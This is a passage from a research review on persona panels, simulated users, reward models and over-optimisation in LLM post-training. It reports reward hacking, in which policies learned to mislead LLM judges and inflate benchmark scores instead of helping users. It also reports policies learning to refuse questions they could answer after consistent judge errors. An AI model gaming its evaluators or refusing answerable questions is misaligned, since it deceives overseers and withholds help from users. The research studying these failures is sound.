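| Full method, with discussion and weighting | 0.922 |

Five bare personas did only slightly better than five prompts without personas, so most of their lead over the single judge came from averaging. The stored answers made a larger difference. They might help because they set the criteria before the model rates anything, as a checklist does. If so, they might also improve a generic rater, but the paper did not test this. The stored answers did not come from real people, so this panel is not grounded in human data.

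The five personas also disagreed very little. Before the discussion, the average standard deviation of their ratings was 0.28 on the five-point scale. For comparison, four ratings of 4 and one of 5 have a standard deviation of 0.40.

*Beyond a Single Judge* also reports that groups of personas disagree about some qualities. Personas with high and low technical literacy ranked the 14 models similarly overall, with a correlation of 0.85, but agreed less on how much control the interfaces gave the user (0.70). The paper does not compare these disagreements with those between the corresponding groups of people.

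### Thirteen simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm

None of these tests used a panel's ratings to train a policy. An early study, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), did, but its panel had no demographic personas. It introduced a cheap simulator of human labellers so that researchers could try out training methods before paying for real labels. The panel had 13 simulated annotators: five versions of GPT-4, four of ChatGPT and four of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The versions differed mainly in their prompts. For training, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels at random.

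They added the variety and the noise because a single GPT-4 prompt was too consistent. Its labels matched the majority of three human labellers 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did (66%). But one person's label differed from the majority of three other people's 35% of the time, while a GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others from the same prompt only 10% of the time. For the 13 annotators, the figure was 26%, or 43% with the flipped labels.

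This variability affected training. Dubois and colleagues fitted reward models to the labels and trained policies against them. With human labels, the policies' win rates rose and then fell as training continued, a pattern called over-optimisation. The noisy panel reproduced this pattern, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. A likely reason for the difference is that a reward model can imitate a consistent rater more accurately than an inconsistent one.

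The over-optimisation came mostly from the random label flips rather than the variety of annotators. It appeared when the researchers flipped a single GPT-4 annotator's labels, but not when they used all 13 annotators without flips. They flipped 25% of labels because that was the smallest share they tried that produced over-optimisation, so the match with human data on this point is partly by design. The flips also reproduce how much people disagree, but because they are random, they don't reflect anyone's taste.

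To check the simulator as a whole, Dubois and colleagues ranked training methods twice, once with simulated annotators supplying the training labels and judging the results, and once with people doing both. The two rankings correlated at 0.98. Some of the ranked systems were ready-made models, such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA model, which are easy to rank because their quality differs so much. Without them, the correlation was 0.94.

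This means the simulator could show which training method works best, but not whether its labels train a good policy. To test that, people compared the trained policies' answers with Davinci003's.

| Labels used to fit the reward model | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 44% |
| 13 annotators with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |

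Training on the most realistic panel's labels did not improve on the starting policy, while training on the single rater's labels gave about half the improvement that human labels did. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend a single consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. They did not report a human evaluation of a policy trained on the 13 annotators without flips, so the flips alone may explain the panel's poor result.

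Human labels led GPT-4's by five points, or about two standard errors, so chance could explain some of the lead. Lee and colleagues later found a tie between human and AI labels, possibly because their labellers and tasks were different. Because these policies learned from reward models, the results don't show what happens when a panel's ratings are used directly as the reward.

### Do personas represent the groups they name?

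A panel that is no more accurate on average than a single LLM could still be useful if it showed how different groups would react. The personas' views must resemble those of real people in each group for this to work, and surveys are one way to check that.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 language models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They measured how answers to 52 questions about attitudes correlated with one another. The personas' answers were much more strongly correlated than people's, so one underlying dimension explained more of their variation. Demographic traits also accounted for more of this correlation among personas than among people, and the personas lacked some of the weaker patterns in people's beliefs.

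A real voter may want both less immigration and higher taxes on the rich. A panel with overly tidy beliefs would contain too few such people, so it might underrate a campaign statement written for them. This is an inference, because the study measured survey answers rather than reactions to drafts. Based on such findings, *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that evaluators count it as a failure if simulated data have a cleaner structure than human data.

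Personas' answers to a single question also vary less than people's. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the most common answer to a question accounted for 30% of people's answers on average, but about 46% of personas' answers with either Gemini or GPT-5-mini as the underlying model. Changing the underlying model can also change the audience that the same personas simulate. When asked whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's personas were less trusting than real people by about half a standard deviation, and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting by about the same amount.

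Demographic details may therefore add little. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compares language models' estimates of group opinions with a baseline that predicts the survey average for every group. The baseline was at least as accurate in 157 of 164 combinations of model and setting. The models came close to the overall average but captured hardly any of the differences between groups. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from Americans in the World Values Survey. Persona prompts did not clearly improve the overall match with people's real answers, and in many cases made it significantly worse. Results for most questions changed little, and most of the distortion was in a few questions and under-represented groups.

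The problem is also worse for smaller groups. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, could judge chatbot conversations from the perspective of different American groups. The model's error rose steadily as the description became more specific, for instance from college-educated people to college-educated Black women, and was generally larger for minority groups. Adding detail to a persona may therefore make it more vivid but less accurate.

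### Reward models also average people away

An ordinary reward model has a different problem with minorities. It learns from real people's choices but gives each output only one score, so it has to combine the choices of people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that fitting the usual Bradley-Terry loss to such choices ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure named after an 18th-century French mathematician. An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

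$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Suppose 60 of 100 readers rank three drafts in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If labellers compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, for an average of 70%, while C averages 20%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, a compromise that nobody ranks last. A majority vote between A and B in the style of El and Zou would choose A, because most readers prefer it, without accounting for the other 40 ranking it last.

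But this compromise is possible only if such a draft exists. If the reward model has only A and B to compare, it also prefers A, and the policy learns to write A for everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how training shifts the policy towards outputs with higher Borda scores. The size of the shift also depends on how likely the policy was to write those outputs before training.

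The gap between a reward model's scores for two outputs can fail to show that readers are divided, although in theory it should be smaller when they are. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models scored disputed pairs about as far apart as pairs on which labellers agreed, even after training on every labeller's choice instead of the majority's. One remedy is to predict a variance as well as an average score for each output. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that its version of this improved both the reward model and the trained policy on four datasets with divided preferences.

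A developer can tell from a variance that readers disagree, but not which readers object. To find out, the developer can record each labeller's group and fit a separate score for each group, though small groups may supply too few labels. A persona panel needs no such labels, and the developer can use it to reject any draft that one group's personas rate badly. However, if a minority's personas could veto drafts in this way, the training signal would depend on the ratings that the survey evidence suggests are least accurate.

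## Which raters hold up when a model is trained hard against them?

No kind of rater has been shown to hold up reliably when a model is trained hard against it. Reward models hold up longer if they are larger, learn from more comparisons or work in ensembles. Judges that reason before scoring appeared to do even better, but researchers who read the outputs found that the policies had learned to mislead LLM judges. None of these experiments used a persona panel, so they are only indirect evidence of how one would perform.

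### How an accurate rater can fail

Accuracy tests measure how well a rater scores a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. A policy trained to raise its score will produce both good drafts and drafts that the rater overrates. As training gets harder, more of the gain in score can come from the rater's mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways in which this happens. The mildest is noise. Suppose a score $s$ is the true quality $q$ plus an independent error $e$, and both are normally distributed around zero. The expected quality of a draft with score $s$ is then

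$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

If the error in the scores varies as much as the quality does, a draft that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. The score is higher than the real improvement, but choosing drafts with higher scores still improves the text, so noise like this cannot make quality fall.

Quality falls only if the rater's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the outputs the rater learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Such a reward model could rank nearly every pair of ordinary answers correctly but misrank most pairs from the trained policy.

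A policy might also manipulate its rater. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

### Where true quality peaks

Human judgements are too expensive to trace this rise and fall precisely, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers fitted smaller reward models to these labels, optimised a policy against each one and tracked the gold model's score. The experiment therefore measures how far the smaller models depart from the gold model, but not how far the gold model's labels depart from what people want.

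Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model, and let $R$ be the gain in gold score, in standard deviations. The curves for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

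Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly quality rises at first and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. Gao and colleagues estimated both from data, and they vary with the reward model's size and training data. For best-of-n selection, the divergence depends only on the number of drafts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With the invented values $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$, the slope of the curve, $\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}} d$, reaches zero at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/(2\beta_{\text{bon}}) = 2$. The divergence there is 4, which corresponds to about 147 drafts.

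| Drafts per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 drafts gives text about as good as choosing from four, even though the reward model scores it much higher. A developer who sees only the reward model's score can't tell how many drafts gave the best text.

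The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$. With $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2.72$, where the divergence is 7.4 and the gain is 1.36. Reinforcement learning generally needs a larger divergence than best-of-n selection both to improve a policy and to over-optimise it, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

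El and Zou's simulated customers chose between two drafts, the mildest selection in the table. Fine-tuning on the winners can change a policy more than selection alone, but their encouraging test with people is weak evidence of what would happen after much harder training.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not raise the peak. It acted like stopping training early, although they caution that this may depend on their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

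### What more labels can buy

Reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance in those experiments. Beyond that, more data helped, but Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons and a maximum divergence of $K$ satisfies

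$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among responses and $p$ is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normally distributed responses is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Once $K$ passes that limit, further optimisation cannot add true quality and may reduce it. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit on $K$ by only about 0.7.

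Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Under that formula, increasing the number from 600 to about 10,000 gives half of the improvement from increasing it to 300,000. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They used best-of-n selection and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, and did not train a policy.

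Collecting fresh labels during training can help more than starting with a larger set. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same training into $k$ rounds, and refitting the reward model in each round so that it doesn't go stale, would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the true quality. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. A developer using a prompted rater has no labels to add and can only rewrite the prompt or switch to a better model.

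### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which rated outputs from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these ratings. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the judges.

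Judges that scored immediately were over-optimised at every size. Most policies eventually earned the top rating of 9 from their own judge while the gold standard's ratings fell. With larger judges, the gold standard's ratings peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall.

The gold standard's ratings of a model kept rising when it was trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but only if the judges had first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary outputs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

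| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Result according to the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores at once | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 14B, scores at once, with rubrics | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, reasons, no imitation | 86.0 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasons, imitates gold standard | 85.9 | Kept improving |
| 8B, reasons, imitates gold standard | 89.3 | Kept improving |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs was a poor guide to how well it would hold up when a model was trained against it. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, and one of the two good results came from the judge with the lowest.

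#### What the gold standard missed

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had achieved their good results by learning to mislead LLM judges instead of helping the user. One policy did so consistently in the more than 100 outputs they checked. They revised the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to guard against this, but the judge kept giving high ratings.

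The outputs also misled a judge that had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The policies built on Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

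The gold standard may have missed the problem because the reasoning judges had learned to imitate it. A weakness that a policy found in one of these judges would then often exist in the gold standard too. The judges that scored without reasoning first had different weaknesses, so the gold standard could expose them. On this reading, the gold standard was a less independent test of the reasoning judges, which were not necessarily more robust.

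When a policy has been trained on one LLM's judgments, approval from another LLM is therefore not enough to show that the policy is good, even if the two models come from different companies. The same caution applies to the earlier Arena-Hard comparisons of checklists, reward models and trained judges, although DPO on a fixed set of answers gives a policy less chance to find such tricks. Evaluation by the same model that supplied the rewards, as in the PB-GRPO experiment with simulated users, is even weaker evidence. Developers need people to read at least some of the outputs.

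Both kinds of judge in the main experiment were fine-tuned on a language model's ratings. The experiment included no reward model fitted to human comparisons and no persona panel. Liu and colleagues also tried one prompted rater, an untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring. Its ratings of the policies rose quickly, but their gold-standard ratings improved only to a limited extent.

### Which biases do the two kinds of rater share?

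Position bias affects LLMs that compare two outputs in one prompt, including personas that vote between drafts. An ordinary reward model scores each output separately, so the order of the outputs can't affect its scores.

Both kinds of rater can favour length. Gao and colleagues saw policies trained against reward models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a grader that rewarded long answers made a policy write longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

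*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that LLM judges also tend to favour their own text. A reward model doesn't write text, so it cannot have this bias in the same form, but one fitted to a language model's labels could inherit that model's preferences. During training, all the drafts come from the same policy, so a uniform bonus for familiar text cancels out, but the policy is still pushed to write more like the rater. In a final comparison between different policies, the bias can determine which one wins.

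#### A small bias can become a rule

A few rating errors can do a lot of damage if they are consistent. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The 750 training questions included some about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and one strict LLM judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers to these. After training, a Llama policy refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. It had not forgotten the capitals, since it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

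When a judge made an isolated error, rewarding a wrong answer to one question, the policy usually learned that answer for just that question. Only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

The effect did not depend on using an LLM as the judge. Yue and Vance replaced one judge with a copy of its verdicts and changed only those on the 12 capitals. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about former capitals when the copy accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. A reward model with a similarly consistent error would presumably cause the same problem. The experiments covered only short factual answers, so it is uncertain whether preferences in open-ended writing spread in the same way. If they do, the prompted 8B model's bias toward question headlines is a more serious fault than random mistakes about individual headlines.

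### What ensembles cured and what they left

One remedy is to combine several reward models in the hope that they don't all overrate the same text. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five reward models to the same data with different random seeds, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. They compared the average score with two more cautious rules. One used the lowest of the five scores. The other subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

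$$r_{\text{cautious}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $k$ scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one draft scores 6, 6, 6, 6 and 11, and another scores 6.5 from all five reward models. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its variance of 4 lowers its reward to 5, so the second draft wins. The second also wins if only the lowest score counts.

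Neither cautious rule showed any over-optimisation in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 drafts. Averaging led to over-optimisation when Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

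Results with real human preferences were less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the members shared the same pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, and differed only in fine-tuning. In the other, the members were also pretrained separately. A larger reward model judged the results of best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries against the starting policy. A single reward model had a win rate of 85.3%, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining.

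Even pretraining the ensemble's reward models separately did not remove the biases they all shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, summaries doubled in length. An assistant trained to be helpful began to answer in lists about half the time, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data used lists. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because vague summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong.

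Their evaluations also showed signs of the problem that Liu and colleagues later found. A prompted PaLM 2 model detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did, probably because the reward model had learned from the same human preferences used in training.

#### Tests and theory from 2026

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern mathematically. Combining enough unbiased reward models brings the policy towards the one the true reward would produce. If the reward models share a bias, the policy instead approaches whatever the bias favours.

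Afrin and Shihab show that the judges' own scores cannot reveal a shared error. If judge $j$ gives the score $s_j = q + e_j$, then for any amount $h$

$$s_j = (q+h) + (e_j-h)$$

A better draft scored by less generous judges could therefore receive the same scores. If all the judges praise a draft, it may be excellent or they may all be overrating it, and the developer needs outside evidence to tell which.

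In one test, four automatic judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, judges chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, and panels of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so these figures may not apply to stronger models.

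Yue and Vance tested a jury of five LLM judges, including models from different companies. The majority rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 correct answers about former capitals. The two policies trained on the jury's votes refused to answer 85% and 95% of the new questions about former capitals that they had previously answered correctly. Using different models did not help because they made the same mistake.

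### What this suggests for personas played by one model

Twenty personas played by one language model share the same pretraining and fine-tuning and differ only in their prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even separate fine-tuning protected less against reward hacking than separate pretraining, so persona prompts seem unlikely to add much protection. Text that misleads the underlying model could mislead most of the personas. Personas might still catch errors that depend on the reader's point of view.

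An ensemble can still be useful when its members share a network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a reward model with three separate scoring layers on one shared network reduced over-optimisation compared with an ordinary reward model. But each of those layers had learned from preference labels, while a persona prompt adds no new evidence about what people like.

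The cautious rules also have a different effect on a panel of personas. Disagreement among reward models fitted to the same comparisons means that at least some of them are wrong, but personas may disagree because they correctly represent people with different tastes. In that case, subtracting a penalty for disagreement would steer the policy away from anything divisive, and using the lowest score would let the least satisfied persona alone determine the score.

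A developer could instead have several language models play each persona and penalise only disagreement between models about the same persona. This would catch some errors made by individual models without penalising differences in taste between personas. It would not catch errors that all the models share, like those of Yue and Vance's jury.

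## What is gained by training the simulated audience on human data?

A developer can train the simulated audience on data from real people, as Jung and An did with clicks. This has worked for simulated users in conversations, where people preferred an assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages over one trained with a role-playing LLM. Training a simulator to rate as people do is newer. It has brought small models' ratings closer to people's, but has so far made little difference to the assistants that learn from those ratings.

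### One assistant, four simulated users

The best evidence comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. In it, Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one assistant, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and varied only the simulated user each copy talked to.

Every simulated user was built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The plain role-player received a goal and instructions to act like a human user, and wrote every message itself. A second version role-played from the opening message of a real conversation, and a third also added a persona from a small pool, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. For the last simulator, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models. It learned to write the message a real user would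 send next and to end the conversation when a real user would. It also started from real opening messages.

Each conversation ran for up to five rounds. Two LLM judges then rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, using the same rubric for every simulator, and the average of their ratings was the reward. The simulated users gave no ratings, so the experiment tests only whether an audience that behaves realistically produces a better assistant.

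To compare the results, 283 people worked with two assistants side by side on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they chose the better of the two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Win rate with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against the starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
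| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long. They often found the one trained with the role-player stiff and full of bullet points.

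Training with the role-player failed, but the judges' scores did not show it. In test conversations with that role-player, the assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, yet people liked the trained assistant no better than the starting model.

#### How much came from fine-tuning?

The human study compared the fine-tuned simulator only with the plain role-player, which had neither fine-tuning nor real opening messages, so some of the gain could have come from the messages. Suh and colleagues tested all four versions on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Language models check each answer against a list of about 11 requirements.

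| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player, real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player, real opening messages and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator led the plain role-player by 7.9 points, of which 3.0 came from using real opening messages and 4.9 from fine-tuning. Adding personas to the role-player with real openings gained 1.1 points, and in a direct comparison the version with personas won 51.0% of the time, which could easily be chance. These personas described how people type and behave rather than who they are, so the result is weak evidence about demographic panels.

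The fine-tuned simulator helped most with creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the assistant trained with the plain role-player. The two assistants did not clearly differ in mathematics or coding. WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulator somewhat because it comes from the same collection as the simulator's training data, although Suh and colleagues kept the test conversations separate.

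#### Larger simulators and unfamiliar users

Larger role-players helped little. When a newer 32-billion-parameter model played the users with personas, the assistant met 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% when the original model played them. The assistant trained with the newer model beat one trained with a 14-billion-parameter role-player of the same generation 53.3% of the time, with an interval that just excludes 50%, so Suh and colleagues' conclusion that size brings no significant gain is slightly too strong. Size mattered more among fine-tuned simulators. Those with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements.

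An assistant can also learn habits that work only with the simulated user it trained with. To test for this, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a second simulator on later WildChat conversations and used it only for evaluation. With this second simulator, the assistants trained with role-players scored between 73.0 and 76.8 out of 100, while the assistant trained with the first fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8. That assistant also did best with every role-player, though by at most a point. This is encouraging evidence that what it learned transfers to other simulated users, but both fine-tuned simulators learned from the same kind of chat, and the scores came from the judges used in training.

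Even the fine-tuned simulator is far from a convincing user. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) counts a conversation as valid if it conveys at least 80% of the user's request, ends properly, avoids basic errors and is classified as human-written by at least one of three detectors of artificial text. Only 14.1% of conversations from Suh and colleagues' simulator passed, compared with 80.2% of real ones. The simulator conveyed 61% of the request on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted to play the user, conveyed 80%, but a detector classified only 10% of its conversations as human-written, against 41% for the fine-tuned simulator.

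Gul and colleagues raised the share of valid conversations to 46.2% by adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. They did not train an assistant with the resulting simulator, so its effect on assistants is unknown.

### Simulators that learn to rate

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained simulators to rate each assistant reply as well as respond to it. In one example, a simulated user asks for help with a browser extension and gets an answer that misses the point. The simulator notes "Misunderstood my setup", rates the reply 2 out of 5, and then sends the message "try something different", which is the only part the assistant sees.

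WildChat contains no such ratings. Naous and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer what the user thought of each reply from the conversation, including the user's next message. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on the messages and the inferred ratings. Gemini found explicit criticism in 14% of the 238,636 turns and praise in 1%. In the other 85%, the user had just asked a follow-up question or moved on, so the rating depended heavily on Gemini's own assessment of the reply. The simulators therefore learned to rate replies partly from AI feedback, even though people wrote the messages they were trained on.

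The most useful check compared the simulators' ratings with people's ratings in 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulator and the people rank the conversations identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Model size | Prompted simulator | Trained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.244 | 0.384 |
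| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 |

Training helped significantly at the two smaller sizes but not at the largest (the interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.10). The prompted simulators improved with size while the trained ones did not, so a much larger prompted model might match or outperform the trained ones. Naous and colleagues did not test one on these conversations, but they compared their simulators with a prompted Gemini on WildChat. Gemini's ratings came closest to the reference ratings, but Gemini had also supplied those.

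#### Do better ratings train a better assistant?

Naous and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several combinations of simulated user and reward. The reward was either the simulated user's own rating or a rating from a separate judge, a prompted 14-billion-parameter model.

| Simulated user (4 billion parameters) | Source of the reward | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|
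| None (before training) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned on messages and ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The small simulator's ratings worked about as well as the larger judge's, and removing the judge more than halved the computation. But when each simulator supplied its own ratings, the assistant that learned from the trained simulator scored only 0.9 points higher than the one that learned from the prompted simulator. Naous and colleagues sampled answers from each assistant three times but did not repeat the training, so this difference could be due to chance. Gemini also graded the benchmark, which may favour an assistant trained on ratings that Gemini helped create.

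The prompted simulator did much better here than the plain role-player in Suh and colleagues' study. Its conversations started from real opening messages and lasted at most three rounds, so its later messages had less influence. No people evaluated these assistants.

### Personas from a person's past choices

Another way to ground a simulated audience is to base each persona on a real person. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) does this for users who have compared chatbot answers. An LLM first guesses which of two answers a user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses and tests the rest on other choices by the same user. The LLM then turns the explanations that pass into a persona, and the method selects some of the user's past choices to include as examples.

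They tested this on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's preferences about chatbots. The table shows how often each rater predicted a user's choice, with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model.

| Rater | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Prompted judge with demographic details | – | 53.9% |
| Prompted judge with a derived persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
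| Prompted judge with past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Prompted judge with both persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Reward model with a derived persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The persona and the reward model together did best, but the persona's contribution was well within the margin of error. Adding the persona improved the reward model in only some of the other tests. Nearly all the accuracy came from fitting the reward model to tens of thousands of choices, most of them made by other people.

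Past choices helped the prompted judge, but the persona did not. A persona is a summary, so it may lose details that the choices contain, or it may be wrong. Ryan and colleagues asked a language model whether each PRISM persona matched what its user had said they wanted from a chatbot. The model found a strong match for 56% of personas, compared with 46–47% when personas were paired with a random user.

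The reward model's lead is probably larger here than it would be on ordinary comparisons, because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed, and a prompted judge is likely to do badly on those. They measured accuracy and did not train a policy. There would still be more reason to think a panel represents real people if it were built from past choices rather than demographic labels, but that would require collecting several choices from each member.

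### Rewarding a simulator for passing as a person

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce one recorded reply, although the same person could have said many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead rewarded a simulator for being hard to tell from the person. An LLM judge sees someone's past messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

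$$r = \frac{\min\{s,5\}-1}{6}$$

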